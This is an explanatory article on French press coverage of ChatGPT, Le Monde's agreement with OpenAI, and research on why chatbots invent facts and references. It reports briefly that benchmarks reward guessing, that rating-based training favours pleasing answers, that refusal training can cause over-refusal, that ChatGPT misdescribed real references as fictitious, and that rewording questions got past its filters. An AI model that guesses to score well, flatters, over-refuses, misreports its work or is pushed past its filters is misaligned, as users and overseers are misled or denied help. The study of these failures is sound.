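# Morgane Tual's reporting on ChatGPT and generative AI in Le Monde

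## Who is Morgane Tual, and what did she report about the generative AI boom?

Morgane Tual is a journalist who covered generative AI for the French daily Le Monde from late 2022, including ChatGPT, image generators, OpenAI and its rivals. Generative AI is software that learns patterns from many examples and uses them to produce text, images or other material. An image generator, such as DALL-E or Midjourney, makes a picture from a written description. ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers in conversation. It is built on a language model, which can write because it was trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

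The San Francisco company OpenAI did much to start the boom with the image generator DALL-E 2, introduced on 6 April 2022, and ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022. Two months after its release, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users. OpenAI (2025) counted more than 300 million weekly users in January 2025, and by February 2026 there were 900 million. Weekly totals leave out most people who visit only once a month, so the real growth was probably larger than these figures suggest. In October 2026, ChatGPT's website was the fifth most visited in the world.

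This account draws on an article Louis Adam wrote for Le Monde, reports by the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) and the daily Aujourd'hui en France, a linguist's study of French headlines, and what Le Monde and OpenAI published about their dealings with each other. It does not draw on Tual's own articles or any biography of her, so it does not attribute any job title, headline, interview or opinion to her. The sources do establish the setting in which she worked.

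### French headlines before ChatGPT

French newspapers already had habits in writing about AI when ChatGPT appeared. Bertin (2023), in *La lexie intelligence artificielle dans les titres de presse français*, searched a press database for headlines and leads (the short summaries beneath headlines) that contained "intelligence artificielle" or its abbreviation, IA. He covered six national dailies from 20 January 2021 to 20 January 2022 and found 82 examples. He then studied the vocabulary and grammar of each to see whether the surrounding words carried praise or blame, and whether AI appeared as an agent that acts or as something companies invest in.

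| Daily | Examples | What stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Le Figaro | 38 | Business and investment in 17, ethics in 5 |
| Le Monde | 24 | Business in about a quarter, ethics in 6 |
| La Croix | 10 | Questions to the reader, ethical worries |
| Libération | 4 | Technical feats, mostly in the arts |
| Aujourd'hui en France | 3 | AI as a public service, for instance against tax fraud |
| L'Humanité | 3 | Suspicion of policing and of a race for power |

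Bertin concluded that enthusiasm for the technology and its profits outweighed ethical concern. He had also expected newspapers to explain a technology that few readers understood, but he found little sign that they did. La Croix ran a series that set out to explore AI, and Le Figaro ran a few headlines beginning with "how" or "why". He found no sign in Le Monde's headlines and leads that the paper aimed to explain the technology.

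Le Figaro strongly influenced the overall balance because it supplied 46 per cent of the sample and wrote about AI largely as an industry. Le Monde gave business and ethics roughly equal room. Its headlines on ethics dealt mostly with regulation, and it usually presented outsiders' opinions rather than its own. A magistrate and a researcher worried that draft European rules left out citizens, while a lawyer welcomed the same draft as progress. One headline, from 17 November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, warned of the threat of manipulative chatbots. It introduced an alert from France's national digital ethics committee about conversational programs that blur the line between human and machine.

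Bertin acknowledged that a headline can explain nothing even when its article explains a great deal. He also finished his work before the excitement over ChatGPT. He does not name Tual, and he prints only part of his sample, so his findings describe Le Monde's headlines in 2021 and cannot be used to describe her reporting.

### The launch of ChatGPT in two news reports

AFP reported on ChatGPT within days of its release. The Taipei Times (2022) printed an English version on 5 December, a day after ensegundos.do published a longer one in Spanish. The agency relied mainly on Claude de Loupy, head of Syllabs, a French company specialising in automatic text generation. He found ChatGPT's advice on what to do about a heart attack clear and relevant, admired its command of language, and thought it gave fewer absurd answers than GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier text generator. Sean McGregor, a researcher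 who runs a database of AI incidents, was struck by its consistency over a conversation and said earlier chatbots had the memory of a goldfish.

De Loupy also had reservations about ChatGPT, which in his view had no access to meaning and could not justify its choice of words. His other criticism is milder in the English version of the report, in the Taipei Times, than in the Spanish version, on ensegundos.do. In the English version, answers to very specific questions "can be off the mark", while in the Spanish version ChatGPT can get such questions completely wrong. He also speaks of "fewer strange responses" in the English version but of fewer "hallucinations" in the Spanish, the usual word for false or invented statements that a language model presents as fact.

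AFP then reported observers' fears that people would use such programs to spread false information and run more convincing scams. The agency also asked ChatGPT about misuse and printed its reply about the danger of chatbots that users cannot tell from humans. The reply was interesting to read but weak evidence, since a language model can write a plausible paragraph on its own risks as readily as on anything else. OpenAI's welcome page was more useful to a reader because it included a warning that the chatbot might give incorrect information, harmful instructions or biased content.

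The longer version in ensegundos.do adds a dispute about values. McGregor said OpenAI had made it incredibly hard to draw opinions out of ChatGPT. When he asked for a poem on an ethical question, the verses described the program as a simple machine with no power to judge. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written on Twitter that people were asking whether AI systems should behave as their users wished or as their makers intended. He expected the question of which values to give such systems to be one of the most important debates a society could have.

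Six weeks later, Aujourd'hui en France gave the subject its front page and two pages inside. *Ce qui se cache derrière ChatGPT* (Licata Caruso and Berrod, 2023) opened with stronger praise than AFP's. Stéphane Roder, head of the consultancy AI Builders, called ChatGPT a real software revolution, comparable to the arrival of the car or the computer. The reporters wrote of its dizzying abilities. It could draft a thank-you email, summarise a study, produce complex computer code in seconds or suggest a recipe for whatever was left in the fridge, and it could handle up to 3,500 words at once. They also noted that its training texts stopped in 2021, so it could not say who had won the recent World Cup in Qatar.

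Their warnings were more practical than AFP's, perhaps because the public had by then spent several weeks with the product:

- Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, feared that people would take whatever ChatGPT produced as true and so spread false news.
- Lê Nguyên Hoang, who heads a cybersecurity company and runs a popular science channel on YouTube, thought it very effective for writers who cared little about reliability. He added that office workers who used it for email would hand OpenAI data about themselves.
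- Félix Aimé, a researcher at the security firm Sekoia.io, considered it a good assistant for writing malicious code faster and for composing fraudulent emails without spelling mistakes. Defenders gained as well, he said, because it saved them hours of code analysis.

Licata Caruso and Berrod also raised the problem of students who let ChatGPT write their homework and presentations, which AFP's report did not mention. AFP gave more attention to the impression of thought that such programs create, and the two accounts differ most on that point. AFP printed de Loupy's denial that ChatGPT has access to meaning, while the Aujourd'hui en France reporters wrote, in their own voice, that it "understands" and analyses text. Readers of the second article would have come away with a more human impression of ChatGPT.

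In both reports, some of the warmest praise came from people who worked in AI. De Loupy's company generates text automatically, and Roder's advises large firms on AI. But Roder said companies would need at least two years to start using ChatGPT, because nobody had yet trained it for a particular industry and legal and copyright obstacles remained. Some companies moved faster. The German publisher Axel Springer launched a news assistant built on OpenAI's technology in September 2023, eight months after the interview, and by January 2025, according to OpenAI, 1,400 people at the Financial Times were using ChatGPT every week.

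### Image generators and working life in Le Monde

Le Monde's coverage in those weeks went beyond chatbots. In *Illustrateurs, codeurs, traducteurs* (2023), written for the 22 January issue, Louis Adam called ChatGPT a technical marvel but said it followed several years of development. He looked at three occupations that the technology had already unsettled, and for each he contrasted the people who sold or welcomed the tools with those who had to live with them.

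Illustrators faced Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E, which turn a short sentence or a few keywords into a picture. People who could not draw were using them for comic strips, book covers and video game prototypes. The picture agency Shutterstock had announced a partnership with OpenAI in October 2022. An illustrator who works as Ombremonde told Adam that colleagues had found the tools rather funny at first. Their mood changed when they realised that the companies had used artists' work to build the tools. On 13 January 2023, a group of authors and artists filed a class action in the United States against Stable Diffusion, alleging that it had been trained on their images without consent. Ombremonde expected future work to consist of correcting machine-made pictures.

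Programmers were already doing something similar. In 2021 GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary where developers share code, had launched Copilot, a tool based on OpenAI's technology that suggests code as the programmer types. GitHub, which sells Copilot, claimed that in popular languages such as Python the tool wrote nearly 40 per cent of the code in files where it was active, and forecast that this share could rise to 80 per cent within five years. Adrien Brunet, technical director of the start-up May, told Adam that he would write the name of a function, let Copilot produce ten lines, correct one and move on. He did not expect to lose his job, but he worried about beginners, because a programmer who has skipped the hard years of learning cannot correct Copilot's code properly. Copilot had also faced a class action over the material used to train it.

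Translators had gone furthest in adopting these tools. A 2018 survey by the European association of translation companies was the first in which more than half of professional translators reported using machine translation. Guillaume Deneufbourg, a translator who also teaches at the University of Lille, thought that well-trained colleagues could translate more with these tools, and that those who could do no better than the machine would disappear. Laurent Vannini, a literary translator, rejected this way of working. He said it reduced professionals to making a machine's output sound human and weakened their position when negotiating fees with publishers.

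### Le Monde's agreement with OpenAI

Fourteen months later, Le Monde became a business partner of OpenAI. OpenAI announced its agreements with Le Monde and the Spanish group Prisa Media on 13 March 2024 (Malay Mail, 2024). Le Monde described its agreement to readers as a multi-year contract and the first between a French media organisation and a major AI company.

OpenAI obtained the right to train its models on Le Monde's articles and a separate right to let ChatGPT draw on them when a user asks about current events. For the second use, OpenAI promised in *Global news partnerships* to provide selected summaries with attribution and links to the original articles. Le Monde specified that its logo, a hyperlink and the titles of the articles would accompany every reference. The contract excludes photographs and anything that news agencies supply to the paper. It also gave ChatGPT a supply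 of recent news, which at least partly addressed the limit that Aujourd'hui en France had described to its readers in January 2023.

Under its partnership with OpenAI, Le Monde can use the company's technology to develop its own projects and talk regularly with its teams. The paper also receives what it called a significant source of additional revenue over several years, but it did not publish the amount. Part of the money counts as payment for neighbouring rights, which entitle press publishers to a share when online platforms reuse their work. The law requires the paper to pass an "appropriate and equitable" portion of that part on to the newsroom. In OpenAI's announcement, Le Monde's chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, described the partnership as a way to bring reliable information to AI users and to protect the paper's revenue.

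Le Monde's reasoning was largely defensive. It saw three dangers in generative AI: the plundering of its articles, false information produced on an industrial scale, and readers leaving for platforms that answer every question without documentation. It judged these risks "probably fatal" for the industry. In 2023 it had barred AI companies from training on its sites without permission, and it now hoped that a first paid contract would make it harder for other companies to refuse to negotiate. One can object that helping to improve an answer engine also gives readers a reason to stay there. Le Monde in effect replied that links and payment were better than having its work taken for nothing.

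Le Monde told readers that the agreement "will in no way hinder our journalists' freedom to investigate" AI in general and OpenAI in particular, and it promised to expand its reporting on the subject in the following months. It attached no outside monitor or procedure to that promise, so readers can judge it only by the articles that followed. The financial tie is a fair reason to question the newspaper's independence, but it is not evidence that the agreement altered any article, including Tual's.

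Le Monde had also added rules on AI to its ethics charter. They bar generative AI from creating editorial content from scratch or replacing editorial staff, but allow it to assist them under strict conditions. The English edition already used AI this way. The translation program DeepL produced a first draft, professional translators reread it, and English-speaking journalists edited and published the result. Vannini had objected to a similar division of labour in the paper. By January 2025, according to OpenAI, Le Monde was using the company's technology to process news dispatches more efficiently and add related content to articles, so that journalists had more time for podcasts, videos and newsletters.

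## How did she explain what these systems do and why they make things up?

This account does not draw on Tual's own articles, so the explanations below come from other writers, who were addressing French-speaking readers in 2023 and early 2024. Later research is relevant to much of what they wrote.

### From one word to the next

A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes its answers one piece at a time. In the Pour la Science article *Derrière les modèles massifs de langage*, Delahaye (2024) explained the process with the unfinished sentence "Le chat joue avec une" ("The cat is playing with a"). He gave illustrative probabilities for the next word: 50 per cent for "balle" (ball), 33 per cent for "souris" (mouse), 16.8 per cent for "pelote" (ball of wool) and 0.2 per cent for "fusée" (rocket). The program draws one of the candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text.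 Because each draw involves chance, the same question can produce different answers.

The probabilities come from training. Christophe Cerisara, an AI researcher at the French research centre CNRS, described the method to Delahaye. The developers feed the model a fragment of a real text, and the model gives every possible next word a probability. The training program measures how far the model was from giving 100 per cent to the correct word, then slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that govern its calculations, to reduce the error. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. Nobody has to label the texts, because the next word is already in the text, so OpenAI could use about 600 billion words. A person who read a 100,000-word book every day for fifty years would read 1.8 billion.

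In practice the pieces are often parts of words. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model may receive as D, EEP, SEE and K. This makes letters hard to count. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds the word contains, it answered two or three each time. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered one.

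The same procedure can produce the title of a book that does not exist. Suppose someone asks in French for reading on idioms, and the answer begins "Je vous conseille *Les expressions*" ("I recommend *Les expressions*"). This table uses invented probabilities and, for simplicity, whole words.

| Text so far | Candidates for the next word | Word drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Je vous conseille *Les expressions* | françaises 40%, idiomatiques 35%, populaires 15%, others 10% | idiomatiques |
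| Je vous conseille *Les expressions idiomatiques* | de (by) 65%, du 15%, en 5%, others 15% | de |
| Je vous conseille *Les expressions idiomatiques* de | Pierre 8%, Alain 7%, Sylvie 5%, others 80% | Sylvie |

The system adds a surname, and perhaps a second author, in the same way. Each word fits the words before it, and the result looks like a real reference. But no step checks the title and authors against a library catalogue.

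ChatGPT gave almost exactly this answer in 2023. In *Les androïdes rêvent-ils de références fictives ?*, Las-Vergnas (2023) asked it for books about the saying "on n'est pas sorti de l'auberge" (roughly, "we're not out of the woods yet"). Its list included *Les expressions idiomatiques*, by Sylvie Bazin-Tacchella and Jacques Denizot. When he asked for details, ChatGPT replied that the book was fictitious.

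A model trained only to predict the next word also converses poorly. Asked for the capital of France, an early GPT model might continue by asking for the capital of Germany. François Fleuret, who heads the machine learning group at the University of Geneva, gave this example in Nota's magazine interview *Le robot qui valait un milliard de singes* (2023). Developers therefore train the model further, first on a smaller collection of dialogues and then with human ratings. People rank several answers to the same question, and developers use the rankings to train a second program to score new answers. They then use those scores to adjust the chatbot's parameters. Meta, Facebook's owner, reported a million human interventions of this kind for its model Llama 2.

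Human ratings make helpful, polite answers and refusals of dangerous requests more likely, but they do not add a fact-check. *Une revue sur les hallucinations des LLM* (Metheniti, Bhar and Asher, 2025) lists training on such ratings among the causes of hallucinations, because it can push a model towards answers that please people and away from those its earlier training supports.

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion work differently. Developers add random noise to captioned pictures and train a program to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes a little of it. A numerical version of the user's description steers each estimate, so a request for a cat on a bicycle favours shapes that appeared with similar captions in training. A hand with six fingers can appear for much the same reason as an invented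 book, because the program estimates well how pictures usually look but has no step that counts fingers.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and his three co-authors asked why such errors arise and why they survive later training. Three of the four were at OpenAI. They began with facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from regularities in its training texts, but nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. When asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

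Their proof connects writing with sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them errors. Any language model can sort the pile if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. A model that sorts badly must then also write false statements:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of plausible errors. For birthdays, V/E is tiny because every correct date has 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training texts at that threshold, and it is usually small after initial training. If nothing distinguishes true dates from false ones, sorting them is no better than tossing a coin and fails half the time. Twice one half is one, and the other two terms are small, so almost every date the model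 writes will be wrong.

Based on this bound, Kalai and colleagues expect that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training texts appear only once, a model fresh from initial training will get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. They assumed error-free training texts, so real models could do worse.

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. For example, a model's best answer might have a 30 per cent chance of being right. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. If a wrong answer loses a point instead, a guess averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and "I don't know" becomes the better choice.

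Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the remaining 40, one answers "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting four right. Without a penalty, the guesser wins by 64 points to 60. If each of its 36 wrong answers loses a point, it loses by 28 to 60. A developer who wants to top the ranking will therefore prefer the guesser unless the test penalizes wrong answers.

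Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each test question how confident a model should be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50 per cent and 9 at 90 per cent. At 75 per cent the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

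The arithmetic is sound, but it does not measure how many hallucinations come from these scoring rules. Some tests already reward caution, including SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, according to *État de l'art*, a review of research on hallucinations by Jara--Mikolajczak (2025). Kalai and colleagues reply that a few special tests achieve little while the best-known rankings still reward guessing. In a May 2026 talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, their co-author Vempala (2026) still described hallucinations as a problem in the most advanced systems.

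### Errors in Nota, bias in La Croix

Fleuret explained errors to Nota's readers by comparing ChatGPT to a child who has learned only French at school. The child may complete "two plus two" with "equals four", but only because the sentence came up in French lessons. He also compared ChatGPT to a smooth talker who poses as an oil tycoon but has never sold any oil. Its answers are so polished that readers trust their content. This still helps explain why people miss hallucinations, since it places part of the problem in readers' own habits.

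His best-known image, which gives the article its title, is less accurate. In it, billions of monkeys type computer programs at random, and someone keeps the one that passes the tests. The image shows that engineers can obtain a working program without understanding it, but it makes training sound like blind luck. In Delahaye's article, Cerisara describes small corrections that each reduce a measured error. The interview also puts the training texts at several billion novels, but the 600 billion words that Delahaye gives for GPT-3 would fill only about six million novels of 100,000 words each.

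Fleuret acknowledged that he had changed his mind. In January 2023 he had written in the Swiss daily Le Temps that ChatGPT has no plan when it composes an answer, but by the time of the interview his own experiments had persuaded him that such programs anticipate later words while they calculate the next one. He also tested ChatGPT on animals with made-up names so that it could not repeat a ready-made answer. He told it that bruixes hunt blozufs, and that flurbs are bigger than bruixes and can kill them when angry. He then asked why blozufs stay close to herds of flurbs, and ChatGPT suggested that the flurbs protected them from predators. After such an example, Fleuret found it hard to say that the program had no capacity for reasoning.

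La Croix's *L’IA, une vision du monde très biaisée* (2023) dealt with a different fault, bias. About 93 per cent of GPT-3's training text was in English and only 1.8 per cent in French. Claire Mathieu, a computer scientist at the CNRS, observed that ChatGPT's default answer resembled an American schoolchild's essay, with an introduction, three ideas and a conclusion. The philosopher Giada Pistilli and six other researchers tested GPT-3 on political subjects in 2022. When they asked it to summarise a passage from Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex*, it described the passage as an incitement to rape. Its summary of an official French report recommending a ban on religious symbols in schools included the claim that the French government was not a democracy.

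This kind of bias is harder to catch than an invented book, because anyone can look up a title but only a reader who knows Beauvoir's text will notice that a summary distorts it. La Croix also reported that ChatGPT's filters blocked openly sexist or racist questions, but that rewording a question was enough to bring the stereotypes back. La Croix proposed more balanced training data and gave the example of Bloom, a model whose training texts were 30 per cent English and 13 per cent French, but offered no evidence that Bloom's answers were less biased.

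Nota described the mechanism more precisely. La Croix wrote that a model finds the most probable continuation, which leaves out the random draw and so cannot explain why answers vary. L’Humanité explained it better in June 2023, writing that ChatGPT gives one of the most probable answers and is not designed to give a correct one.

### A test of invented references

Las-Vergnas, an education researcher at the University of Paris-Nanterre, measured how often ChatGPT produced one kind of hallucination, fictitious scientific references. From 18 to 21 May 2023, he asked the free version for references from 2010 to 2020 on six subjects, in French and then in English. He looked for each one in Google Scholar, a search engine for academic publications. He counted a reference as fictitious if he found no work with the same title and authors, or if the work fell well outside the period.

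| Subject | Fictitious, French | Fictitious, English |
|---|---|---|
| Sociology of social networks | 100% | 50% |
| Education | 100% | 20% |
| Artificial intelligence | 60% | 0% |
| Personalised medicine | 100% | 10% |
| Renewable energy | 100% | 70% |
| Neuroscience | 80% | 10% |
| Average | 90% | 27% |

The test was small, and the rates include some real works with the wrong date. Google Scholar may also have missed some French publications, but these problems are unlikely to explain such a wide gap between the languages. Las-Vergnas suggested that ChatGPT could reproduce references to the most cited English works whole because they had appeared many times in identical form in its training texts, while for rarer French works it joined fragments of different references. Kalai's result on facts that appear only once is consistent with this, but Metheniti and colleagues report mixed evidence.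 Some studies link accuracy to the amount of relevant training text, while another found no significant link between a subject's popularity and errors about names, dates and places.

By July ChatGPT had improved in English. Las-Vergnas asked ten times for one list of real references on education and one list of invented ones, and every item on the "real" lists was genuine. But ChatGPT gave the same ten references each time, in a different order. In French, half the items on the "real" lists were still invented.

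He also found that ChatGPT did not reliably identify its own mistakes. Its replies described every reference it had supplied as fictitious, yet many of those he checked were real. He warned readers not to treat such replies as introspection, since the same process produces both the replies and the references. These rates describe the free version of ChatGPT in spring 2023 and should not be applied to later systems.

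### How the warnings have aged

The free version of ChatGPT that Las-Vergnas tested in spring 2023 could not look anything up. Fleuret saw no technical obstacle to connecting ChatGPT to the web, and said he would be far less surprised if it cited sources within two years than he was by what it could already do. Nine months later, OpenAI's agreement with Le Monde provided for summaries with links. Jara--Mikolajczak describes the basic method, in which a search program finds relevant documents, adds them to the user's question and passes everything to the model. The model can still misreport these documents, so readers need to check that a linked page exists and supports the sentence citing it.

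Researchers have also trained models to decline to answer. One method, R-Tuning, collects the questions a model answers wrongly, replaces those answers with refusals and trains the model on the result. This can make the model refuse too often. A later version reduced that problem but did not always do better than simply instructing the model to say "I don't know" when it did not know the answer.

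Researchers still disagree about whether hallucinations can be eliminated. Metheniti and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that language models will always produce some, whatever their design or training data. Kalai and colleagues argue instead that errors are inevitable only in models that have just finished initial training. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer a fixed list of questions and do sums, and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use as a general chatbot. How far a chatbot can reduce errors by refusing to answer depends on how many refusals users will accept.

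Delahaye's warning about mathematics has aged worst. In January 2024 he wrote that chatbots were unsuited to logic and mathematics, and he had good examples, such as an answer that 3 multiplied by itself ten times was even and another that gave 101 as a prime multiple of three. By November 2026, in *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) could cite AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow. They also cited a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In physics, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found that the best models performed strongly on every test it examined. Experts reviewed cases that had counted as errors and traced 63 per cent of them to faults in the tests,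 such as incorrect reference solutions.

These results also bear on the common claim that a language model "only predicts words", which broadly describes its first stage of training and how it produces text but is a poor guide to what it can do. Kalai and colleagues point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time, which tells us little about the thinking behind the words. Fluent style does not help a proof pass a proof checker, so a model that could only imitate the look of a proof would fail. The checker also tests the answer from outside the model. ChatGPT had no such test when it recommended a nonexistent book, and most questions people put to a chatbot have none either.

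The warning about bias has more support. In 2025, Metheniti and colleagues still listed repeating social stereotypes among the effects of training data. They also noted that some methods for detecting hallucinations fail in languages with little available text. This does not show how large the gap between French and English is in late-2026 models.

Reliability has improved greatly but remains uneven. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants, and put them to 18 models. The five best answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be consistently right across repeated attempts and all the variants in a group. Visual questions accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. For example, models from several companies miscounted the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them in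 the foreground of a picture. Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly because a failure would be surprising, so their figures do not give an error rate for everyday use. But they show that a model that answers a question correctly may get it wrong when someone asks again in slightly different words.
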